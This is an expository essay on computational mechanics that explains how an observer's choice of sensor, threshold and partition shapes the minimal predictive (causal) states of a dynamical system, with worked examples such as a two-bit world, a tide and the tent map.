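# How minimal predictive states depend on the observer's sensors, coarse-graining and time scale

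## What a predictive state is and how a sensor fixes it

A minimal predictive state is the smallest summary of an agent's past observations that predicts its future observations as well as the whole past does. For example, a forecaster with a century of hourly barometer readings can discard most of them and predict the next reading equally well. The predictive state is the information the forecaster has to keep. The idea is used in physics, statistics and machine learning, and is appealing partly because it doesn't require a list of the important variables in advance. If the state of the world means whatever predicts an agent's observations, does the same world have different states for agents with different sensors?

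### Sensors and partitions

The microstate of a system is its complete state at one moment, which fixes the probabilities of everything that follows. For a gas, it consists of the position and momentum of every molecule. An agent can't observe the microstate directly and relies on a sensor. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore model a sensor as a function from microstates to readings. Usually a great many microstates give the same reading. A noisy sensor would instead assign each microstate a probability distribution over readings. Shalizi and Moore leave out this complication, and so does the example below.

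A partition of a set divides it into non-overlapping cells that together cover the whole set. Every noiseless sensor induces a partition of the microstates, in which two microstates share a cell when they give the same reading. The partition doesn't depend on how the cells are labeled, so a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer of equal precision induce the same one. In a less obvious example from Shalizi and Moore, measuring the pressure and volume of an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules induces the same partition as measuring its temperature and entropy.

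Partition A is finer than partition B, and B coarser than A, if the two are not equal and every cell of A lies inside a cell of B. Two unequal partitions are incomparable if neither is finer than the other. A pooled sensor reports the readings of two sensors at once. Its cells are the non-empty overlaps between a cell of one sensor's partition and a cell of the other's. When the two partitions are incomparable, the pooled partition is finer than both.

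As the microstate changes over time, the sensor produces a sequence of readings. That sequence, with its probabilities, is the observed process. The microstates form a Markov chain, meaning that once the present microstate is known, earlier ones don't help predict the future, but the readings may not form one. Shalizi and Moore give the example of a particle that moves at constant velocity past a sensor that measures only position. The latest position does not determine the next one, but the latest two do, because their difference gives the velocity. Histories of readings can therefore hold information that no single reading holds, so a predictive state has to come from histories. In some systems, an infinite history even identifies the exact microstate, except in cases of probability zero, and the sensor's partition is then called generating.

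### Causal states

The standard construction comes from computational mechanics, a branch of the physics of complex systems that began with a 1989 paper by James Crutchfield and Karl Young. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, traces it to the study of turbulence, where physicists had records of a fluid's velocity at one point and wanted to infer the dynamics that produced them. By the mid-1980s they could estimate equations of motion directly from such records, but only if they happened to choose a mathematical form that suited the system. If they chose badly, the method failed and gave no hint of a better form. The new construction was meant to remove that choice, though the modeller still had to choose what to measure.

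Crutchfield puts the rule in one line: "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future." Written out, two histories h and h′ are equivalent when

Pr(future readings | h) = Pr(future readings | h′)

for every possible sequence of future readings, of whatever length. A causal state is a class of histories that are all equivalent in this sense. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe the same partition as the end of a series of refinements. Begin by grouping histories that give the same probabilities for the next reading. Split those groups wherever the probabilities for the next two readings differ, then the next three, and continue. In the limit, the members of each group agree about the entire future.

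The number of causal states can be smaller or larger than the number of readings. A fair coin has two readings but one causal state, since every history of tosses gives the same forecast. The moving particle has more causal states than readings, because histories that end at the same position belong to different causal states if the velocities differ. Shalizi and Moore add a physical case in which the sensor draws a useless distinction. The rod-shaped molecules of a nematic liquid crystal are symmetric end to end, so an instrument that recorded their average direction as an arrow would record one of two opposite arrows by chance, and both arrows correspond to the same causal state.

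Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the present causal state and the next reading together determine the next causal state, so an agent can update its state one reading at a time and discard the history. The causal states also form a Markov chain, even when the readings do not. The causal states and their transition probabilities are together called the ε-machine of the process.

### Memory and remaining uncertainty

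Two numbers describe how hard a process is to predict, and they measure different things. Statistical complexity is the entropy of the distribution over causal states,

Cμ = −Σ p(σ) log₂ p(σ),

where the sum runs over the causal states σ and p(σ) is the long-run probability of each. It is the average memory, in bits, that optimal prediction needs. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next reading that remains when the agent knows the whole past, or, equally, when it knows the causal state:

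hμ = H[next reading | whole past] = Σ p(σ) H[next reading | σ],

where H stands for entropy in bits. A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit and a statistical complexity of zero: it is as unpredictable as a two-valued process can be, and no memory helps. A signal that repeats a fixed pattern with period 8 has an entropy rate of zero and a statistical complexity of 3 bits, because the agent has to know its place in the cycle and nothing more.

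A third quantity, the excess entropy E, is the amount of information that the past carries about the future. It never exceeds the statistical complexity Cμ. An agent generally has to store more information than it gains about the future, and Shalizi and Crutchfield warn against reading E as the memory of a process. For a Markov chain in which each reading corresponds to exactly one causal state, Cμ = E + hμ, where hμ is the entropy rate.

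### Why no coarser partition will do

The causal states are the coarsest partition of histories that loses no predictive information. They lose none because all the histories in a causal state give the same forecast, so the agent can forget which of them occurred without predicting any worse.

The other half of the claim is that any further merging makes prediction worse. Suppose another partition has a cell that contains histories from two causal states. An agent that knows only the cell has to average two different forecasts, and the result has more entropy than the two forecasts have on average. Say one causal state gives a probability of 0.9 that the next reading is 1, the other gives 0.1, and both are equally common. An agent that keeps them apart has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next reading, while one that merges them predicts 1 with probability 0.5 and has a full bit of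 uncertainty.

A partition that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore differ from them only by splitting them further, ignoring histories of probability zero. This is Shalizi and Crutchfield's refinement lemma. Splitting states never lowers the entropy of their distribution, which is the statistical complexity, so the causal states are minimal among equally good predictors. If their complexity is finite, they are also unique, because any equally good predictor with the same complexity is the same partition under other labels, again ignoring histories of probability zero.

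The proofs of these results assume discrete readings at discrete times, a stationary process (one whose probabilities do not drift), exactly known probabilities, and an agent that predicts from the past of the process alone. They also concern futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that an agent interested only in the next few readings could merge causal states that differ only in their predictions of later readings, which would give it a simpler state that predicts the next few equally well. Most importantly, the theorems start from a given observed process. They establish one best partition of the histories that a particular sensor produces, but they do not establish how the best partitions for different sensors are related.

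What the agent sets out to predict also shapes the partition, even when the sensor stays the same. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, take one record of actions and observations and derive different causal states from it for different tasks. In their example an environment hides a single bit. One action replaces the bit with a fresh coin toss, the other holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. An agent that wants to predict observations under every possible series of actions needs infinitely many causal states, because in a long run of holds the odds on the hidden bit can take ever new values. Now connect the environment to a simple controller that never holds the bit for more than two steps before tossing again. The stream of actions and observations that the two actually produce has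 only finitely many causal states. (With actions in play, the states for the first task are those of predictive state representations, which describe a history by its forecasts for future tests; bisimulation applies a related grouping to the states of a system.)

Besides sensors and aims, agents differ in how much data, memory and time they have, and in the class of models they use. Crutchfield (1994) argues in *The Calculi of Emergence* that what an observer finds ordered or random depends on all of these. The definitions above assume that every agent has enough data, memory and time, and a broad enough class of models. This is unrealistic, but it isolates the effect of the sensor, because no difference between two such agents can come from one being slower or knowing less about the statistics of its own readings.

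### The two-bit world

The example used throughout is a world of two bits, x and y. Its four microstates are written 00, 01, 10 and 11, with x first. At each step, x flips with probability 0.1 and y flips independently with probability 0.3. In the long run, all four microstates are equally common.

One agent has a sensor for x. The chance that x is 1 at the next step is 0.9 if x is 1 now and 0.1 if x is 0, whatever the earlier readings were, so the readings form a Markov chain. All histories that end in 0 therefore make up one causal state, and all histories that end in 1 make up another. Each state has probability one half, so the statistical complexity is 1 bit. A second agent with a sensor for y also has two causal states and a statistical complexity of 1 bit, with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3.

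The pooled sensor reports both bits. After a reading of 00, the next reading is 00, 01, 10 or 11 with probabilities 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03. Each of the four readings gives these probabilities in a different order, so each leads to a different forecast and is a separate causal state. The four states are equally likely, so their entropy is 2 bits.

| Sensor | Cells of microstates | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per step) | Excess entropy (bits) |
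|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | {00, 01}, {10, 11} | 2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| y | {00, 10}, {01, 11} | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| pooled | {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | 4 | 2 | 1.35 | 0.65 |

The single-sensor agents need the same amount of memory, but one bit of it gives the x-agent about half a bit of information about its future and the y-agent about an eighth of a bit. The cells also show that equal complexity does not imply equal states.

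The two agents' causal states can't be compared directly, because one agent's histories consist of x-readings and the other's of y-readings. In this world, though, they can be compared as sets of microstates. The latest reading fixes the causal state, so each causal state corresponds to the set of microstates that give that reading. The x-partition is not finer than the y-partition, because its cell {00, 01} contains one microstate with y = 0 and one with y = 1. The y-partition is not finer than the x-partition either, because its cell {00, 10} contains one microstate with x = 0 and one with x = 1. The two partitions are therefore incomparable.

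The x-agent's causal state carries no information about the y-agent's, which is a stronger separation than a failure to nest. The two bits never influence each other, so however long the x-agent watches, it should still give y = 1 a probability of one half. Each agent predicts its own readings as well as is possible from their past, and neither has made a mistake that more data or more thought would correct.

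In this example, the pooled sensor reveals the world both agents live in, the one with four microstates. But the pooled sensor is still only another sensor. If we add a third bit that neither agent can detect, the pooled partition becomes as partial as the other two were, and nothing in the pooled readings shows it. An agent that builds its notion of state from observations alone can never tell from them whether a sensor it lacks would reveal further distinctions.

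Researchers still consider the observer's role unresolved. *Causal memory and structural complexity of correlated quantum sequences* (2026), which extends the theory to quantum systems, lists it first among its directions for future work. For the classical case, there are three main views of what the dependence on sensors means. The first is that an observer sets the question by choosing what to observe and predict, and the system's dynamics then determine the answer, including the predictive state. The second is that descriptions based on different sensors can be incompatible, so that a state that is definite in one is not definite in the other. The third is that some states are shared, because every observer with a good enough sensor will arrive at them.

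## The view that the observer chooses the question and the dynamics fixes the state

Shalizi and Moore came to this view through the old problem in thermodynamics of whether a macrostate is a fact about a gas or about the person who describes it. A macrostate is the set of microstates that share the few numbers physicists use to describe the gas, such as its pressure and volume.

Some physicists, including E. T. Jaynes, treated entropy as a measure of what an observer doesn't know. Shalizi and Moore object that, on this view, an ice cube would melt because somebody had become sufficiently ignorant of it. In *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, Shalizi (2004) also argues against equating thermodynamic entropy with an ideal observer's uncertainty about the microstate. Reversible mechanics leaves that uncertainty unchanged as the system evolves, and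 each new observation reduces it on average. If entropy were this uncertainty, it should therefore fall over time, but in an isolated system it rises or stays the same.

The purely physical answer also has a problem, because if macrostates were purely objective, physicists should have no choice about which ones to use. In practice they describe the same fluid by bulk totals in thermodynamics and by densities that vary from place to place in hydrodynamics. The hydrodynamic partition is much finer, and experiments support both theories.

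In a paper begun in 2000 and published in a journal in 2024, Shalizi and Moore argue that the subjective side is right about the choice of what to predict and the physical side is right about the states that predict it.

### From observables to causal states

A simplified tide illustrates the procedure. Its microstates are four phases that the water passes through in a fixed order, one per time step: above the mean level and rising, above it and falling, below it and falling, and below it and rising.

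The agent begins by choosing observables. Suppose it has a gauge that reports only whether the water is above or below the mean level. This gauge partitions the phases into two cells of two phases each. A single reading is a poor basis for prediction, because after "above" the next reading is "above" half the time.

Next, the agent refines the partition by using histories. The microstates compatible with a reading of a followed by a reading of b are the ones that give b now and that came from a microstate that gave a:

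F(a, b) = F(b) ∩ T F(a),

where F(a) is the set of microstates that give the reading a, and T moves every microstate one step forward. After "below" and then "above", the water can only be rising above the mean level. Two readings are always enough to identify the phase of this tide. In other systems, longer and longer histories keep cutting the cells into smaller pieces.

Finally, the agent groups the histories into causal states, which removes every distinction that doesn't help to predict the readings. The tide's four phases lead to four different forecasts, so none of them merge. There are therefore four causal states, and the statistical complexity is 2 bits, although a single reading carries only 1 bit.

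After the agent's one decision at the start, the causal states are, in Shalizi and Moore's words, "completely out of our control". Two agents with the same gauge and enough data must arrive at the same four states, whatever they believe or care about.

Shalizi and Moore also hold that each causal state corresponds to a region of the space of microstates, which some instrument could in principle detect directly. This is true when every microstate has only one possible past, as in reversible mechanics. When the dynamics involve chance, two histories with different forecasts can end in the same microstate, in which case the present microstate alone does not determine the causal state.

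### Four relations between readings and states

The latest reading and the causal state each divide the histories into cells, and the two partitions can be related in four ways. They coincide for an ideal gas near equilibrium. Its present pressure, volume and temperature predict their own future as well as the whole record does, and any difference in them makes a difference to the forecast. In such cases the statistical complexity has a physical meaning. Because the microstate fixes the reading S,

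Cμ = H[S] = H[microstate] − H[microstate | S],

which is the information that the reading gives about the microstate. The x-agent in the two-bit world is in this position. Its reading cuts the uncertainty about the microstate from 2 bits to 1, a reduction equal to its statistical complexity.

The causal partition is finer when the latest reading omits something from the past that still matters, as with the tide gauge. Shalizi and Moore's physical example is hysteresis in ferromagnets, where the response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied earlier. A physicist can predict the response from that history or from the present field and magnetization. Shalizi and Moore argue that present variables can replace the history even in spin glasses, which are magnets with conflicting interactions between their atoms and memory over an enormous range of time scales. Such a material lingers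 near one or another of many local minima of its energy, so the present probabilities of being near each minimum can serve as the variables, though the list is very long.

The causal partition is coarser when some differences between readings have no consequences for later readings. The clearest case is the two opposite arrows for a nematic liquid crystal, which should be counted as one reading. A variable may also add nothing once the agent knows the others, or the dynamics may scramble it completely between observations, as in a gas measured once a year. Shalizi and Moore find it hard to name irrelevant variables within statistical mechanics, since physicists have been removing them for a long time.

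They give no example in which the two partitions are incomparable, but a machine with a work light is one. Each job takes the machine two steps. Whenever it is free, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to start a job or stay idle for a step, and its light is on during jobs. The three microstates are idle, first half of a job, and second half of a job. The light groups the two halves together. Prediction requires grouping idle with second half, because a coin toss follows both. First half must be separate, because the light is then certain to still be on at the next step.

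| Partition | Cells |
|---|---|
| By latest reading | {idle}, {first half, second half} |
| By causal state | {idle, second half}, {first half} |

Neither partition is finer than the other. An agent that used only the latest reading would miss a distinction that matters and keep one that doesn't. An agent that has once seen the light off can do better by counting the steps since then. (Researchers call this the Even Process, because the light always stays on for an even number of steps.)

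The example also complicates one of Shalizi and Moore's formulations, which introduces good macrostates as the coarsest refinement of the observed partition that predicts its own future. The work light's causal states do not refine its readings. A refinement would have to keep all three microstates apart, even though two of them lead to the same forecast.

### The missing variable

When the causal partition is finer than the observed one, the agent can complete its observables with an extra variable. Shalizi and Moore define a minimal factor partition as one with the fewest cells whose overlaps with the observed cells yield the causal partition. Numbering the causal cells inside each observed cell 1, 2, 3 and so on, then grouping all the cells that share a number, produces such a partition. Its number of cells equals the largest number of causal cells inside any one observed cell.

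The numbering is arbitrary, so the missing variable is usually not unique. For the tide, one numbering pairs the two rising phases with each other and the two falling phases with each other, which makes the missing variable the direction of the water. Another pairs "rising above" with "falling below", and the missing variable is then whether the water is moving away from the mean level or back towards it. Either variable, combined with the gauge reading, identifies the phase. Similarly, if the pressure and volume of an ideal gas are known, either the temperature or the number of molecules completes the description.

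What all the candidates share is the amount they add. If Z is any variable that completes the reading S, then

H[Z | S] = H[causal state] − H[S],

and the right-hand side doesn't mention Z. For the tide it is 1 bit. So the dynamics fixes how much is missing but leaves open which instrument to build, and Shalizi and Moore hand that choice to practical considerations such as ease of measurement. They admit that none of the candidates may be measurable. The agent can then fall back on its history, and for the tide this is easy, because the water is falling exactly when the previous reading was "above".

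The completion adds only what helps predict the original readings. An agent that measures the tide's direction starts from a different partition than the agent that measures its level, but both end with the same four states because both need the phase to predict their readings. In the two-bit world, the x-agent's readings already coincide with its causal states, so the procedure stops at once without adding y. Whether different starting points lead to the same states therefore depends on how the dynamics connects the observables.

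Shalizi and Moore conclude that every question has a definite answer but that "Nature has no preferred questions." On this view, thermodynamics and hydrodynamics coexist because they are answers to different questions about a fluid, and neither is more objective than the other.

### Complexity and the choice of threshold

Shalizi had already used causal states to argue that complexity need not be subjective. In 1999 Crutchfield and Shalizi's *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* examined thermodynamic depth, a measure proposed by the physicists Lloyd and Pagels. The depth of a macrostate is the information needed to identify the sequence of macrostates that led to it. Lloyd and Pagels gave no rule for choosing the macrostates, and without one the depth can take any value. If everything counts as one macrostate, the depth is zero. If a macrostate is split into n equally likely copies that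 differ only in name, the depth grows in proportion to log n.

Crutchfield and Shalizi propose using the causal states instead. One of their examples is a ring of three hidden states. At each step the system either stays where it is and emits a 0 or moves to the next state and emits a 1, with equal probability. The output is a sequence of fair coin tosses however many hidden states the ring has, so it has only one causal state. They also prove that the depth grows at least as fast with any other set of states that predicts equally well.

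This removes the arbitrariness for a given sequence of readings, but the same paper gives an example where a small change of sensor transforms the result. The logistic map is a deterministic rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). If a sensor reports whether x is above 1/2, its readings behave like tosses of a fair coin, and there is one causal state. Raising the threshold to about 0.854, the larger of the two numbers that the map sends to 1/2, gives a new sensor that reports "high" exactly when x is above 1/2 now and will be below 1/2 at the next step. In the old sensor's readings, this corresponds to heads followed by tails.

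After a high reading, x is below 1/2, so the next reading is always low. The probability of a high reading then rises to 1/4, and further low readings raise it to 1/3, 3/8 and on towards 1/2. Because it keeps rising until another high reading occurs, the agent has to remember how long ago the last high reading was. The agent needs infinitely many causal states, with a statistical complexity of about 2.71 bits, to track a system whose readings from another two-valued sensor look like coin flips.

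Crutchfield (1994), in *Observing Complexity and The Complexity of Observation*, described effects of this kind as distortions, in which measurement can make a classical, deterministic process appear infinitely complex and irreducibly uncertain. The word implies an undistorted picture, and Crutchfield and Shalizi call the one-state account the correct description of the logistic map because the threshold at 1/2 gives a generating partition, so that an unending record of readings identifies x exactly. Shalizi and Moore are more permissive. They hold that an observer can legitimately ask about either threshold, and that the dynamics determines the answer in each case.

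### Which changes of measurement leave the states alone

Jurgens and Brodu (2024) make a stronger claim in *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines*, which presents a method for estimating causal states from almost any kind of data. They point out that one-to-one transformations of the readings, including nonlinear ones, do not change the ε-machine. They infer that the ε-machine is an intrinsic property of the process, "robust to changes in measurement".

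The statement about one-to-one transformations is easy to prove. Let g be a one-to-one recoding of single readings, and apply it to every reading in a sequence. The recoded history g(h) occurs exactly when h occurs, and the same goes for futures, so

Pr(g(future) | g(h)) = Pr(future | h).

Two histories therefore give the same forecasts after the recoding if and only if they gave the same forecasts before it. For instance, swapping the labels 0 and 1 does not change the causal states.

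If the change merges readings, the proof fails because a recoded history can match more than one original history. In the two-bit world, replacing the pooled sensor with the x-sensor merges 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, which reduces the four causal states to two. The reverse replacement adds information and turns two states into four.

Jurgens and Brodu's illustration, a change of reference frame, preserves the information in the readings only for some instruments. Rotating the axes is a one-to-one recoding if the instrument records all three coordinates of a particle. If it records only the first coordinate, it measures a different quantity after the rotation, and the old readings cannot be recovered from the new ones.

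The recoding also has to work on one reading at a time. If an observer reports each toss of a fair coin together with the next toss, the full record loses no information, but each pair reveals the first half of the next pair, so the process has two causal states instead of one. Calling the causal states "intrinsic" to the process is therefore fair if "process" means the sequence of readings, but false if it means the physical system behind them.

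### Whether the arbitrariness has only moved

A critic can accept all of this and say that the subjective element has only moved from the macrostates to the choice of observables. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, made a version of this argument against Crutchfield and Young. They imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and a sensor that regularly records l if the dot is on the left and r if it is on the right. The record consists of alternating runs of r's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. Together, the sequences from wheels of many different speeds form a context-free language, which a machine can check with a single stack for memory because it only has to match one count against another.

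If the sensor reports three regions instead of two, the language has three counts to match and belongs to the more demanding context-sensitive class, even though the wheels have not changed. Kolen and Pollack conclude that neither the number of states nor the class of machine can be an objective property of the underlying system.

Critics are right that the system alone does not determine the minimal predictive states. But Shalizi and Moore's claim is about the system and the sensor together. The states depend on which sensor the observer chooses, but once the sensor is fixed, the system's dynamics determine them and the observer has no further choice.

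Several philosophers take similar positions on thermodynamics without calling it "subjective". Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, call the theory resource-relative, while Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, call it relational. In a set of slides, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó list "objective but observer-relative" among the features of macrostates. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) presents a rival theory of macrostates with the same structure. It weighs the accuracy of a description against the computation and measurement it requires, but it also starts from a given "observable of interest".

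Velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but this is not a defect because a formula converts velocities from one frame to another. Shalizi and Moore give no such formula for sensors, so the objection still applies. For the x-agent and the y-agent, none exists, because neither agent's state carries any information about the other's.

Shalizi and Moore suggest a way to rank observables. They define predictive efficiency as E/Cμ, the share of stored information that helps predict the future, and say that a coarser description emerges from a finer one if its efficiency is higher. In the two-bit world, the efficiency is 0.53 for the x-sensor, 0.33 for the pooled sensor and 0.12 for the y-sensor, so the x-description emerges from the pooled one but the y-description does not. The ranking is objective, but it is based on predictability, so it gives an agent whose livelihood depends on y no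 reason to switch to x.

They acknowledge other gaps in their account. They assume that a large mechanical system can legitimately be treated as if it were random, and they suspect that the way such systems mix their microstates justifies this. They don't know why so many good macroscopic variables, such as energy and volume, are totals over a system's parts, though they guess that totals over nearly independent parts are statistically well behaved. They also can't say why almost all good variables are derivatives of thermodynamic potentials, the energy-like functions from which physicists calculate a system's other properties. Perhaps physicists kept the potentials for which this was true. Shalizi and Crutchfield had left for future work the related question of how the causal states of a continuous system change as measurements become more precise.

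The puzzle that bears most directly on Shalizi and Moore's conclusion is about temperature. The direction of a liquid crystal's molecules is a useful variable for liquid crystals but not for an antiferromagnet, as one would expect if every system and every question had its own variables. Temperature, however, is useful for almost everything, and it plays much the same role in systems whose microscopic physics is completely different. They write that, as far as they know, nobody can explain this.

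## The view that different sensors give incompatible descriptions

On Shalizi and Moore's account, observers with different sensors ask different questions, and their answers can all be true together. A rival view is that the answers can exclude one another. In quantum mechanics, no state of a particle gives both its position and momentum definite values, and physicists call such quantities complementary. Beim Graben and Atmanspacher (2006) argue in *Complementarity in classical dynamical systems* that complementarity also arises in classical physics. They argue that two arbitrarily chosen partitions will generally give incompatible descriptions, even though the system has a definite microstate.

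Beim Graben and Atmanspacher agree with Shalizi and Moore that the observer picks the partition and the dynamics determines the rest. But Shalizi and Moore judge a partition by how well its states predict, whereas beim Graben and Atmanspacher judge it by whether a long enough record identifies the microstate.

### What an unending record can reveal

Symbolic dynamics studies a system through the sequence of cells it visits. Earlier readings help to narrow down the present microstate. Later readings can narrow it further, because the dynamics must carry the present microstate into the cells that the sensor reports afterwards. The sensor's partition is generating if, apart from cases of probability zero, each record with no beginning and no end comes from a single microstate.

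The tent map is a simple example. It moves a number x between 0 and 1 to 2x if x is at most 1/2, and to 2(1 − x) otherwise. Suppose a sensor reports at each step whether the current number is above 1/2. Each reading halves the range of possible starting values, so n readings confine the starting value to an interval of length 1/2ⁿ, and an infinite sequence of readings determines it exactly.

If the threshold is at 0.6 instead, even an unending record can't always identify the starting point. The tent map sends both 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.9, so all their later readings agree. Their first readings also agree, because both numbers are below 0.6. The same is true of every other pair x and 1 − x between 0.4 and 0.6. A single threshold separates all such pairs only if it is at 1/2. Beim Graben and Atmanspacher call a microstate epistemically inaccessible if no unending record identifies it uniquely.

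### Compatible, incompatible and complementary partitions

The full record of a partition P determines the answers to some yes-or-no questions about the microstate but not others. Each question corresponds to the set of microstates for which the answer is yes. Let B(P) be the family of sets corresponding to the questions whose answers the full record determines. B(P) always includes the empty set ∅ and the set X of all microstates, because the answers to those two questions are the same for every microstate. The definitions below all ignore sets of probability zero.

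| Relation between P and Q | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | B(P) = B(Q) | The two full records settle the same questions |
| Incompatible | B(P) ≠ B(Q) | One record settles a question that the other leaves open |
| Complementary | B(P) ∩ B(Q) = {∅, X} | The records have only trivial questions in common |

Two generating partitions are always compatible, because each one's record completely determines the system's state. "Incompatible" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary use, since two sensors can be incompatible even when one record contains all the information in the other. In the two-bit world, the pooled sensor and the x-sensor are incompatible by this definition, although anyone with the pooled record can work out the x-record from it.

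Beim Graben and Atmanspacher illustrate complementarity with a square X whose points are the microstates. The dynamics leaves every point where it is. One sensor partitions the square into left and right halves and reports which half contains the microstate, and another does the same for the top and bottom halves. Since nothing moves, each sensor repeats its first reading forever. The left–right record therefore determines only whether the microstate is in ∅, the left half, the right half or X, and the top–bottom record determines only whether it is in ∅, the top half, the bottom half or X. The partitions are complementary because these two families of sets share only ∅ and X.

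The parallel with quantum mechanics is about which states an observer can establish. With the left–right sensor, an observer can establish at most that the point is in, say, the left half of the square. The left–right reading is then certain, but top and bottom each have a probability of one half if all points in that half are equally likely. The reverse holds for the top–bottom sensor. Both readings would be certain only in a state confined to a quarter of the square, and an observer can't establish such a state from either sensor's record alone.

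Two agents can be compatible in this sense and still have different predictive states. For the tent map, a sensor that divides the interval into four equal cells and a sensor with a single cut at 1/2 are both generating, so they are compatible. The single-cut sensor in effect reports fair coin tosses one at a time, so it has one causal state. The four-cell sensor reports each toss together with the next, so it has two. The single-cut agent never knows where x is now, because its past readings carry no information about the present value. It can work out where x was only from later readings.

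### Oscillators, entanglement and the firefly box

The unmoving square is an extreme case, since repeated readings add nothing. *Epistemic Entanglement due to Non-Generating Partitions of Classical Dynamical Systems* (beim Graben, Filk and Atmanspacher, 2012) gives an example with motion, which can be pictured as a weight on a spring. One sensor reports whether the weight is to the left or right of its resting point, and another reports whether it is moving left or right. If the sensors take a reading every half period, both position and velocity reverse between readings. The position record just alternates between left and right and never shows the direction of motion, so the two records are complementary.

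The complementarity of position and velocity depends on when the observer takes readings, and it disappears when the readings are a quarter period apart. The position a quarter period from now is proportional to the present velocity, so two successive position readings give the signs of both position and velocity, as do two successive velocity readings. The two records then carry the same information, although they only narrow the microstate down to one of four regions.

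Beim Graben and colleagues also define a classical counterpart of entanglement, the quantum condition in which two particles have a definite joint state but neither has a definite state of its own. They couple two oscillators and consider a sensor that reports the sign of the sum of the two displacements. For a suitable coupling and sampling interval, this sign reverses at every step, so "the sum is positive" is as specific a state as its readings can establish. The record from a sensor on one oscillator reveals the sign of each displacement, but it does not determine the sign of the sum when those signs differ. They call the state epistemically entangled because it is definite for the joint sensor but not for the local one.

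The resemblance to quantum entanglement is only formal. Entangled particles can violate Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly measurements can be correlated if every measured quantity already has a definite value. The oscillators always have definite positions and velocities, so joint readings of them at any moment stay within these limits.

The later essay *Complementary Observables and Non-Boolean Logic Outside Quantum Physics* (Atmanspacher and beim Graben, 2015) uses a thought experiment by the mathematician David Foulis. A firefly is in a box with one window at the front and one at the side. The front window shows whether its light is on the left or right, the side window shows whether it is at the front or back, and both stay dark when the firefly isn't glowing. An observer can look through only one window at a time. The two views are incompatible but not complementary, because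 either one shows whether the firefly is glowing.

The essay also tightens the definition of compatibility by requiring both partitions to be generating. The position and velocity sensors that take readings every quarter period would then no longer be compatible, although their records carry the same information, and a coarse sensor would not be compatible with an exact copy of itself. The 2006 definition avoids both problems.

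Atmanspacher and beim Graben suggest that mental states could show quantum-like features in an entirely classical brain if mental states are cells in a partition of brain states and that partition is not generating. This explanation is possible, but it depends on an assumption about mental states that the essay does not test.

### What a misplaced cut does

A partition that isn't generating also distorts what an observer measures. Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, moved the tent map's cut away from 1/2 and computed the topological entropy of the readings. This is the rate at which the number of possible sequences grows with their length,

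h = lim (1/n) log₂ N(n) as n grows,

where N(n) is the number of different sequences of n readings that can occur. With the cut at 1/2 every sequence can occur, so N(n) = 2ⁿ and the entropy is 1 bit per step.

With the cut at 3/4, which corresponds to Crutchfield and Shalizi's raised threshold on the logistic map, a high reading is always followed by a low one. The number of possible sequences grows with their length as 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, which gives a topological entropy of 0.69 bits. The entropy rate, which takes the probabilities of the sequences into account, falls from 1 bit to 0.68. An observer who took either figure for a property of the tent map would underestimate the map's entropy by almost a third. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which is a property of the system itself, is the highest entropy rate that any partition yields, and a generating partition attains it.

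Bollt and colleagues tried 1,024 positions for the cut. The entropy was zero when the cut was at either end of the interval, since only one reading is then possible. But it did not fall steadily toward the ends, because sequences can disappear and return as the cut moves. The sequence low, high, high, high, low is possible when the cut is at 3/8, impossible at 5/16 and possible again at 1/4. The entropy was similarly irregular for the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional chaotic system, and for data from a chemical reaction. An observer therefore can't assume that moving the cut slightly closer to the correct position will bring the measured entropy closer to the true one.

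The amount of memory useful for prediction also depends on where the cut is placed. In *Causation Entropy from Symbolic Representations of Dynamical Systems*, Cafaro, Lord and colleagues (2015) estimated how many past readings of the tent map help to predict the next. They found none with the cut at 0.5, three at 0.444, four at 0.47 and five at 0.516. They conclude that causality itself is "observer-dependent". Their results support only the narrower claim that the set of past readings that improve the forecast, which they call causal structure, depends on the cut. The tent map itself, which generates each value from the previous one, was the same in every case.

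Observers could get compatible records by each finding a generating partition, but these partitions are often hard to find. For one-dimensional maps, a reliable method is to cut where the map turns, as at the peak of the tent map. Beyond one dimension, *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (Li and Lan, 2026) describes the partitions in use as empirical. It reports that mathematicians have proved the existence of rigorous generating partitions only for hyperbolic systems, in which stretching and contraction are uniformly well behaved.

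Seward (2014), in *Krieger's finite generator theorem for actions of countable groups I*, recounts a 1970 theorem by Wolfgang Krieger that qualifies this claim. It applies to invertible systems that have no repeating cycles of positive probability and are ergodic, meaning that they can't be split into separate parts that never mix. If the entropy of such a system is less than log k, it has a generating partition with k cells, so two cells are enough when the entropy is below 1 bit per step. But the theorem ignores sets of probability zero, whereas Li and Lan want an exact one-to-one match between paths and records. It also allows cells of very complicated shapes, so a partition can exist in Krieger's sense even if nobody knows how to build a sensor for it.

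Li and Lan propose a numerical method for systems that move continuously. They choose surfaces that the path crosses repeatedly, using the rank order of successive values to find good ones, and then look for the cell boundaries on those surfaces. They applied the method to four standard chaotic systems. For one of them, the Chen system, they initially needed eight symbols, which they reduced to four by arguing that the two halves of the pattern would become symmetric with enough data. The resulting partitions are well motivated but not proven to be generating. Li, Guo and Lan (2025), in *The symbolic partition with generalized Koopman analysis*, report a widely held view that noisy experimental data have no generating partition, although one can still look for a partition of the underlying noiseless system.

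### Three meanings of "incompatible"

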